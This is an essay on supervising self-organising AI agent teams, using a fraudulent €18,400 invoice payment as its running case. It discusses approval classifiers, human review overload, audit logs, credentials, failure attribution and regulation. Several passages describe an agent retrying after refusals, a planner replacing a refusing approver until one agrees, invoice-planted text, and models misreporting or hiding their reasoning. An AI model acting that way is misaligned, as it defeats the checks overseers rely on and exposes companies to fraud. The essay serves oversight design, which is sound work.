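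Jing's models cost $0.22 per decision on average, or $88 for 400 payments, but the most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. Anthropic counts auto mode's separate classifier calls towards usage on business and developer accounts. For bank transfers, either cost is small compared with one fraudulent payment, so the choice should depend on coverage and consistency.

Inconsistent approval decisions are a particular problem with a persistent planner, because a repeated request may eventually get through, whereas a fixed rule would give the same answer each time. After a refusal in auto mode, Claude is instructed to look for a safer way and can continue working. The ordinary prompts return after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run there may be nobody to prompt, and Claude then keeps working after the third refusal, although the refused action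 doesn't run. If each attempt at a dangerous action had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), though repeated attempts probably aren't independent.

A model-based gate can also miss the same problems the team misses. The classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, and models from one company tend to make similar mistakes. The gate's accuracy also depends heavily on what the model reads. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 models approve or refuse actions. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description, and 98% when they read a summary that separate software had generated from the actual tool call. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test.

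The two kinds of gate can work together. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* for its agent governance software keep the policy decision deterministic and require a refusal if the evaluation fails. A related Microsoft specification lets models contribute facts but leaves the verdict (allow, warn, deny or escalate) to a policy.

This division would suit the Hallam payment. Auto mode's classifier would receive the €18,400 transfer and the user's request that Claude clear the invoices, but not the invoice itself or the results of a search in the accounts, so it couldn't detect that the account was new. A fixed rule could compare the account with the last one paid and hold the transfer. A model could still judge whether a vaguely worded invoice is for goods the company ordered.

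An outside gate can also add up what different agents do. Kodathala and colleagues built one that limits the number and total amount of actions within a period. If such a limit applied to each supplier, splitting the Hallam payment between two payers would no longer avoid the director's signature.

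## What can a human supervisor usefully review?

Many gates pass difficult cases to a person, which helps only if that person can judge them in the time available. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that people can no longer do this once agents produce work faster than people can understand it.

### When output exceeds review capacity

Software that coordinates agents typically treats a job as finished when the agent has written a word such as "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open, and the agent has confirmed this twice. These tests show that the process ended, but not that the result is right. In the invoice job, a run that paid the fraudster posing as Hallam Paper would pass the same tests as a correct run.

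Somebody else therefore has to check the result, usually a reviewer who signs it off. Romanchuk and Bondar call the formal right to make a decision "authority". "Capacity" is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D if

Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

In words, the decision took effect, and nobody had both the right to make it and the ability to understand it.

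Let G be the number of decisions per day that need approval, and H the number a reviewer can properly verify. When G is far above H, Romanchuk and Bondar argue, the reviewer signs on the strength of substitutes such as a green tick from automatic tests. The log looks the same either way, because it records only the approval. They give five conditions for this outcome:

1. Agents can produce more decisions than any fixed group of people can verify.
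2. Each decision needs a person's formal approval.
3. Nobody is responsible for a batch of decisions as a whole.
4. The organisation puts speed ahead of thorough review.
5. Authority attaches to each decision separately.

### 200 changes and one reviewer

Suppose agents submit 200 code changes a day, each change takes ten minutes to understand, and the company has one reviewer. Reviewing one day's changes would take more than 33 hours. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer can verify 48 changes, so G (200) is about 4.2 times H (48). A reviewer who signs off on all 200 in that day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

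Whether this creates a vacuum depends mainly on the fourth condition. If the reviewer may leave work unsigned, the queue grows by 152 changes a day, and everyone can see that the company has a problem. If the manager expects 200 signatures, nobody can see the problem because there is no queue.

The weakest step in Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is the claim that even partial verification suddenly becomes impossible beyond some ratio of G to H. The reviewer could study 48 randomly chosen changes properly and leave the rest unread. If four of the 200 were faulty, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67%. Sampling gives little protection against any particular fault, but the company would learn a lot about the day's batch, provided somebody is responsible for the batch and can stop it.

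The three remedies in the paper are to make somebody responsible for batches, to limit the agents' output, or to let the system decide openly and hold the organisation accountable for the results.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that more automatic tests make the responsibility vacuum worse, because a reviewer with fixed time spends more of it on test results and less on the code. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Their argument is about who understands a decision, not how often decisions are wrong. Tests that reject faulty changes leave fewer faults for the reviewer to miss, so a company could have such a vacuum and still make few mistakes.

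### How carefully people review agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the pace of the code. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful about approving the agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading secret files, without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to check requests less.

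In the largest experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and changed the text of one permission prompt in each session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode's classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

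The result may overstate how careless people are at work, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic published it to promote auto mode. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most of those requests are probably harmless.

People did much better with fewer and clearer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these unwanted actions. The prompts described each action in plain language, and participants saw unwanted actions often enough to stay alert.

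Approval prompts from coding agents are often less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

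Reviewers may also scrutinize finished code less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half, while comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. Improvements in the agents might explain it, and the researchers couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality.

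People supervising a team of agents may not see enough to review its work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee could not tell what subagents were doing or what instructions they had. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

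### Less to review, or more capacity to review it

Organisations had this problem long before AI. Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) draws on Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human thinking to explain the form of organisations by the information they have to process. The less people know about a task in advance, the more they have to find out and decide while doing it. Rules cover routine cases and staff refer exceptions to their managers, but too many exceptions overload the managers. Galbraith offers four responses, two that reduce the need for information and two that increase the capacity to handle it.

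| Strategy | Effect | With 200 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Slack resources | Less to process | Run fewer agents or accept later delivery |
| Self-contained tasks | Less to process | Give each product its own agents and reviewer |
| Vertical information systems | More capacity | Show the reviewer what each change affects |
| Lateral relations | More capacity | Let the reviewer ask the colleague who knows the code |

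To review every change, the company would need five full-time reviewers, or software that cuts each review to 2.4 minutes without hiding anything important. If the company can safely exempt 150 of the changes, the other 50 take 500 minutes, slightly more than one reviewer's day.

Romanchuk and Bondar object that such measures only raise the threshold, because agents can always produce more. That is true in principle, but a company decides how many agents it runs and only needs enough capacity to review their output.

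A better display lets a supervisor review more only if it gives the supervisor facts to judge. If the planner's summary shortens a review from ten minutes to two, the supervisor may just be accepting the planner's opinion faster.

### Plan, grants, actions or result

A supervisor of the invoice team could approve four different things:

| Object | Number to review | Could reveal | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
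| Plan | One | A missing checker | A forged invoice |
| Grants | One for each type of agent | A reader with access to the bank | Misuse of legitimate access |
| Actions | 400 payments and any other requests | A payment to a new account | One invoice split into two payments |
| Result | One report | Odd totals or patterns | Anything the report omits, and the money has already gone |

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate doesn't show that users are better at spotting danger in plans, because they may reject a safe plan for taking the wrong approach.

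Approving a plan can also widen the agent's permissions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, one option at the end of planning approves the plan and starts the work in auto mode. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the same option turns off nearly all further permission prompts instead. A supervisor who agrees with the plan may therefore give the agent far more freedom than the plan requires.

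Approving grants in advance helps only if it settles what the system may do. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that came back to them for a decision. Overall they blocked only 40% of unwanted actions, compared with 60% for the people who were asked to approve each action. Yan recruited some participants for this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised. For the invoice team, a rule to "ask about payments" would also postpone the decision, whereas a grant that excludes access to the bank would settle it.

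### What Claude Code's launch prompt shows

Claude Code asks for approval of a plan when it launches a dynamic workflow. The prompt in the terminal lists the planned phases and offers to run the workflow, cancel it or show the script ("View raw script"). How often the prompt appears depends on the permission mode, as Anthropic explains:

| Mode | When the launch prompt appears |
|---|---|
| Manual or accept edits | Every run, unless the user has turned it off for a named workflow |
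| Auto | First launch only, and never with ultracode on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive runs | Never; the session's other permission rules decide |

Since auto mode is now the default, many users will see this prompt at most once. Approving a workflow that checks spelling also removes the prompt for a later one that pays invoices. The classifier still reviews most of the subagents' actions, but no person has to look at the new plan.

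For the 400 invoices, the phases might be "find invoices", "extract details" and "check details". That list would look the same whether the checkers open the invoices or see only the extracted details. The script shows which they do, as well as the agents' roles, whether every invoice gets a checker, when each loop stops and what happens to failed results. A loop that keeps creating approvers until one agrees would take only a few lines, and a reader who knows some JavaScript could spot it.

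The script doesn't show the full text of prompts that are completed at runtime. In the earlier example, the checker's prompt contains `${JSON.stringify(r)}`, which the runtime replaces with the details from one invoice. The supervisor approves this template before any agent has read the invoices, so they can't see text that a supplier has planted in one of them. The script also doesn't show what the subagents will decide, and it may not list their tools, which can be defined in separate files.

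Once the run starts, a person can open any agent in the progress view and read its full prompt, recent tool calls and result. This helps in investigating one suspicious invoice, but reviewing all 801 agents for a minute each would take more than 13 hours.

Reading a workflow's script is more worthwhile when the workflow is reused. Claude Code saves the script of every run as a file, so a supervisor can compare this month's script with last month's and read only the changes. The user can turn off the launch prompt for a saved workflow, and that choice applies to the workflow's name within the project. L3M has a stricter rule for build scripts. Eisenach and colleagues tie approval to the exact text that the person read, so any edit cancels it.

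### Reviewing what nobody can undo

Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake would have serious consequences. Review in L3M depends on a similar distinction. L3M saves the old version of a file before an agent changes it, so agents can edit their own files without asking. Shell commands can have effects that L3M can't undo, so by default each one goes to review.

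L3M exempts irreversible actions from review if a person has limited their reach in advance. For example, agents may fetch pages from approved websites without review because the capability token lists those sites. Exempting payments in the same way would be safe only if the token listed the permitted accounts, not just the bank's website.

A second model first labels the action safe or risky and may suggest a safer way to do the same work. The agent can accept the suggestion, withdraw its request or defend the request. If the two models still disagree after another round, a person sees the action, the agent's reason for it and the second model's verdict. When nobody is present, L3M refuses the action by default.

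Eisenach and colleagues measured this on the 37 coding tasks they used to test L3M's restrictions. Shell commands made up about a quarter of all tool calls. The reviewer eventually judged about 90% of them safe. Agents switched to a safer tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the command in 2%. Only 2.4% ended in a disagreement that would go to a person. Each review added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds. Each attempt used roughly 50% more tokens, and the success rate hardly changed.

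If 2.4% of the 200 daily changes also reached the reviewer, there would be about five, and the reviewer could study them all in under an hour. But the experiment measured the effort of review, not its accuracy. No person took part, because the researchers fixed the answer to every disagreement beforehand. When the reviewer objected at first, about nine in ten second rounds still ended with a verdict of "safe". The agent may have given good reasons or persuaded the reviewer without them.

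A person who sees only disagreements also misses every mistake the two models share. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's reason can leave out where a value came from. In the Hallam case, the reviewer would need to know that the account number came only from the invoice.

The company can instead use a fact, such as a change of bank account, to choose which invoices the supervisor reviews. Holding those payments for a few days leaves time to cancel them, a form of slack in Galbraith's sense. If 12 of the 400 invoices list a new account, reviewing them for ten minutes each takes two hours, whereas reviewing all 400 would take almost 67. Each request should show the old account, the new one and a record of the phone call to the supplier. The company can also test the supervisor with the forged invoices it plants to test its checkers.

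## Who answers for the team's actions, and what records does that need?

Suppose the company discovers a month later that its €18,400 went to a fraudster instead of Hallam Paper. The preparer, both approvers and the payer stopped existing when they returned their results. Somebody still has to work out what happened, explain it to Hallam and bear the loss.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known little, and blaming the whole organisation, because that excuses each member. He preferred to judge people by their own contribution and by what they could have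 known.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Many people write, test and sell a program, so each can blame the others or the computer. Nissenbaum warned against treating liability as a substitute for accountability. An insurer can compensate a victim without anyone explaining or correcting the mistake.

Causing a harm, being answerable for it and being liable for it are therefore separate, and short-lived subagents make each harder to establish.

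An action helped cause the loss if the money would have stayed in the account without that action. An investigator can ask an office clerk what the instructions were, but a subagent's context is lost when the subagent ends unless the harness saved it. Rerunning the same prompt may give a different answer.

Whoever is answerable for a decision must explain it and put things right, and the approver, an AI model, can't do either. The company can ask the same model why it approved the draft, but the model has no memory of the decision, so its answer will be a guess. The text a model writes while it works is also becoming a weaker record. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

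Only people and organisations can be held liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for wrong information from its website's chatbot, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. A company will usually find it just as hard to deny responsibility for what its subagents do. Cases involving several companies are harder, for instance when the planner delegates work to an agent that another firm runs. Each firm then needs evidence of what its own agents did.

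### What a record has to hold

An ordinary log of tool calls would show that the payer sent €18,400 to a certain account, and perhaps that an approver had agreed. To reconstruct the team, the company also needs to know:

- which agent created which, including any that the planner replaced
- the prompt, context, model and grant that each agent received at its creation
- what the agents passed to one another, and what their summaries left out
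- who or what approved each action, and what information they had
- which person or organisation the team was acting for

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) has the most detailed proposal for such records. The harness would record every "state transfer", meaning any movement of information between an agent's context, its saved history, its long-term memory and the outside world. The paper distinguishes eight kinds of transfer, such as reading a web page, saving a memory, taking an action and undoing one.

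Two of the eight, delegation and compaction, matter most for a team that designs itself. Delegation passes a task, some information and some permissions to a subagent. Compaction shortens a long context by replacing older material with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If compaction drops the instruction "phone before paying a new account", the loss won't appear in a log of tool calls.

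Each record includes the time, the acting component, the principal, the current permissions and any approval, with a count of how often an agent has used that approval. It also lists the inputs and outputs, the trust level the harness assigns to each source, and the checks it ran. A delegation record adds the task, the permissions passed on and the result returned. The harness writes all of these records itself because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

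The records form a hash chain. If rᵢ is the new record and H is the function that computes digests, the harness stores

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Editing or deleting an old record changes its digest, so the stored digests after it no longer match. This doesn't help with events that the harness never recorded, such as the entries Jing's log lost when several programs wrote to it at once. It also gives little protection against an operator who can rewrite the whole chain, a case that Shah and Kathrotia exclude.

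The design was tested on 240 runs, half of them with a planted fault. In some of the faulty runs, a summary dropped a user's rule. In others, an agent reused an approval after the harness had undone earlier steps, or a subagent exceeded its permissions. A program then traced each fault back through the records.

| Records available | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Standard activity trace (OpenTelemetry) | 10.8% |
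| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| All transfer records | 98.3% |
| The same, without the links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |
| The same, without approvals and saved-state links | 65.0% |
| The same, without what each summary dropped | 83.3% |

The links between inputs and outputs made the largest difference, presumably because they let the program follow a false fact from one agent to the next. The 98.3% is a best case, because the researchers designed both the faults and the records that were supposed to reveal them, and didn't test systems in production.

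The records themselves are cheap. They averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. If each of the 801 subagents in the invoice workflow produced ten records, the total would be

801 × 10 × 524 bytes ≈ 4.2 megabytes

The full prompts and documents take more space, and the company has to restrict access to them because they contain suppliers' data. Checking whether a summary has kept a rule in different words also requires an extra model call.

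For the accounts department, ID numbers would help at least as much as digests. If the harness puts the invoice number on every record, an investigator can find the few dozen entries about the Hallam invoice without reading those for the other 399. Those few dozen entries should include the first approver's refusal, which a log of completed payments would leave out.

### From an agent back to its principal

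A name such as "approver-2" distinguishes an agent from others in the same run, but it doesn't show who is behind it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey schemes that make this connection with signed credentials. In the invoice team, a scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. An employee logs in and starts the job. The company's software issues the planner a credential that names the employee and permits the planner to clear invoices.
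2. The planner creates a payer and derives a narrower credential for it. The signatures prevent the planner from adding permissions that it does not have.
3. The payer presents its credential with the payment request. The payment software checks the signatures and the permissions before it acts.
4. The harness saves the whole chain with the payment: payer, planner, employee, company.

Some of the schemes tie a credential to one specific operation. Two current industry standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent (a protocol for communication between agents), specify how a service checks who is connecting, but Zhou and Zhang describe the permissions they convey as coarse.

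The company must also be able to withdraw permissions, because a subagent can keep working after its planner has changed the plan. One of the surveyed systems, VERA, keeps a graph of who authorised whom. Suppose the invoice team and the payroll team share a checker. When the company cancels the invoice job, VERA removes the link between the invoice team and the checker. The checker then keeps its access only because the payroll team still authorises it.

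Outsiders may not know whose agent they are dealing with, for example when a supplier receives strange messages from one. Shah and Kathrotia mention a national scheme in China that links every agent to a verified legal principal. Two public agencies each hold part of the link, so identifying an owner requires a separate legal order for each agency. The scheme adds little within a single company, because the company already knows that the agents are its own.

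A chain of credentials could also help enforce separation of duties. Sandhu's history-based rule failed for planners because two agents with different names might not be different parties. With the chain, the harness could treat all agents that one planner created as a single party. The preparer and both approvers in the Hallam case would then be one party, and the harness would refuse the payment until somebody outside the team approved it.

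However, verifying an agent's identity does not show that its decision was correct. If a malicious invoice takes over the planner, the planner's credential remains valid and the payment appears properly authorised.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Research on this question began with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains the logs of 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program had assembled the team for that particular task.

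The aim is to find the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ(i, t) be the same run with the action of agent i at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

If several errors qualify, the benchmark counts the earliest. In 2025, the best results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the right agent and 14.2% in naming the right step. Three experts also found the task difficult. They spent 84 hours labeling the logs, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

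Methods have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects through the map, and judges whether correcting each one would have saved the run. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in that table at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. On Who&When, it found the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 52.7%.

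These results depend heavily on the kind of failure. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program on labelled failures. It found 90.9% of errors that researchers had planted, but only 27.1% of those that arose naturally in another benchmark. On agent frameworks missing from its training data, it was right 49.0% of the time, no better than always blaming the last step (49.4%). A planner that keeps inventing new kinds of team would probably cause the same problem.

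Long logs also make it harder to find the step at fault. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows the handovers backwards, so the model doesn't have to read the whole log in full. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps, this method identified the exact step in 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the fourth benchmark in the table, TraceElephant, in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They also included teams that a program assembled at runtime.

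| Benchmark | Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 184 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | 300, with planted errors | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Chen and colleagues, rerunning parts of the task | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

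Stronger models still often fail to identify the step that caused a failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply gave logs from Who&When to twelve models. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short logs, with 52.4% of steps right, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long ones, with 39.3%. The second figure seems to rest on only 28 logs. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For one Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. Models may therefore perform poorly partly because they don't use information they have already extracted.

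More complete records also make failures easier to trace. The logs in Who&When contain what agents wrote but not what they were given to read, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. In their own benchmark, the same method found the right step in 30% of runs with complete records, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% when the description of the team was also missing. A company that saves only its agents' answers therefore loses much of what an investigation could find.

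Researchers also disagree about which error to blame for a failure. Who&When blames the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues treat an error as recoverable for as long as a later agent has the job of catching it, and they blame that agent if it fails to. For the Hallam payment, the first rule points to the planner's original instruction to use whatever bank details were on the invoice. The second points to the later step where the team lost its chance to recover. An investigator who hadn't read the planner's narrow instruction to the second approver would probably blame that approver for the lost chance.

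*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that many failures have several defensible explanations, and that benchmarks accepting only one answer have therefore understated how well models attribute failures. The argument is convincing for the Hallam case, because the company would want to correct both the first instruction and the replacement. It also implies that a program's identification of "the responsible agent" is a poor basis for assigning blame. Shah and Kathrotia similarly separate technical attribution from legal and organisational responsibility.

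### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific legal duties. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants.

- Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use, which includes overriding and stopping it.
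- Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amendment that EU lawmakers agreed on in 2026 postpones them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

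The three articles don't exempt a team that forms after deployment, because their duties apply to the whole system for as long as it is in use. But Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, grants or the creation of subagents. It sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A provider could log every tool call, omit which agent created which, and still argue that it complied.

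For the same biometric systems, Article 14 requires separation of duties. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act requires natural persons, so a planner couldn't satisfy this rule by creating another agent.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change the provider did not plan for that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A provider that describes runtime teams in its first assessment can probably avoid a new assessment for each team, so the limits in that description are very important.

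Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) fits such teams better, though it is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, make particular people accountable and define which steps need human approval. It also recommends giving each agent an identity that can be traced to a supervising agent, a user or a department. A subagent created during a task could meet this recommendation by being linked to its planner, provided the planner's identity can be traced to a person. The framework does not call for a record of every prompt and every permission granted.

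NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to plan a project and collect comments. The paper imposes no duties. In it, NIST asks, among other things, how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf and whether an agent's identity details should last for only one task, which are the right questions for temporary subagents.

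None of this would require the company to keep the records it needs for the Hallam payment, because paying suppliers is not on the EU's high-risk list and the other two texts are not binding. The company has to set its own requirements, or agree on them with its software supplier, before the job starts.

### Who answers for the Hallam payment?

With complete records, an investigator could work backwards from the bank statement:

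1. The transfer carries the payer's credential, which leads to the approved draft.
2. The approval came from the second approver. Its saved prompt shows that it had to check only for missing fields.
3. The creation records show that the planner started this approver after another one had refused the same draft.
4. The first approver's full report says that nobody had phoned Hallam. The planner's summary says only that a subtask failed.
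5. The planner's credential leads to the employee who started the job, and the saved settings show that the harness allowed the planner to replace an approver after a refusal.

The fraudster and several steps inside the team together caused the loss. The most useful step to correct is the planner's decision to replace the approver, because that decision would have defeated other checks too.

The employee who started the job is easy to blame because their name is on the approval, but Romanchuk and Bondar point out that an approval looks the same in the records whether or not the person understood it. If the launch prompt listed only "extract details, approve, pay", the employee had no reason to expect that a refusal could be bypassed. The manager who decided that the harness would let planners replace approvers had more control over the outcome and can change the setting. By Thompson's standard,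 that manager is more responsible if they could have foreseen the problem. Making one person responsible for the whole batch in advance would avoid part of this dispute.

The company will normally still owe Hallam Paper €18,400, because paying the fraudster didn't settle the debt. It may recover some of the money from the fraudster, its bank, an insurer or the software supplier. Recovery from the supplier depends largely on the contract, and the supplier will probably argue that the company configured the harness badly. The company can answer that only if it has kept records of the settings, the prompts and the first approver's refusal.
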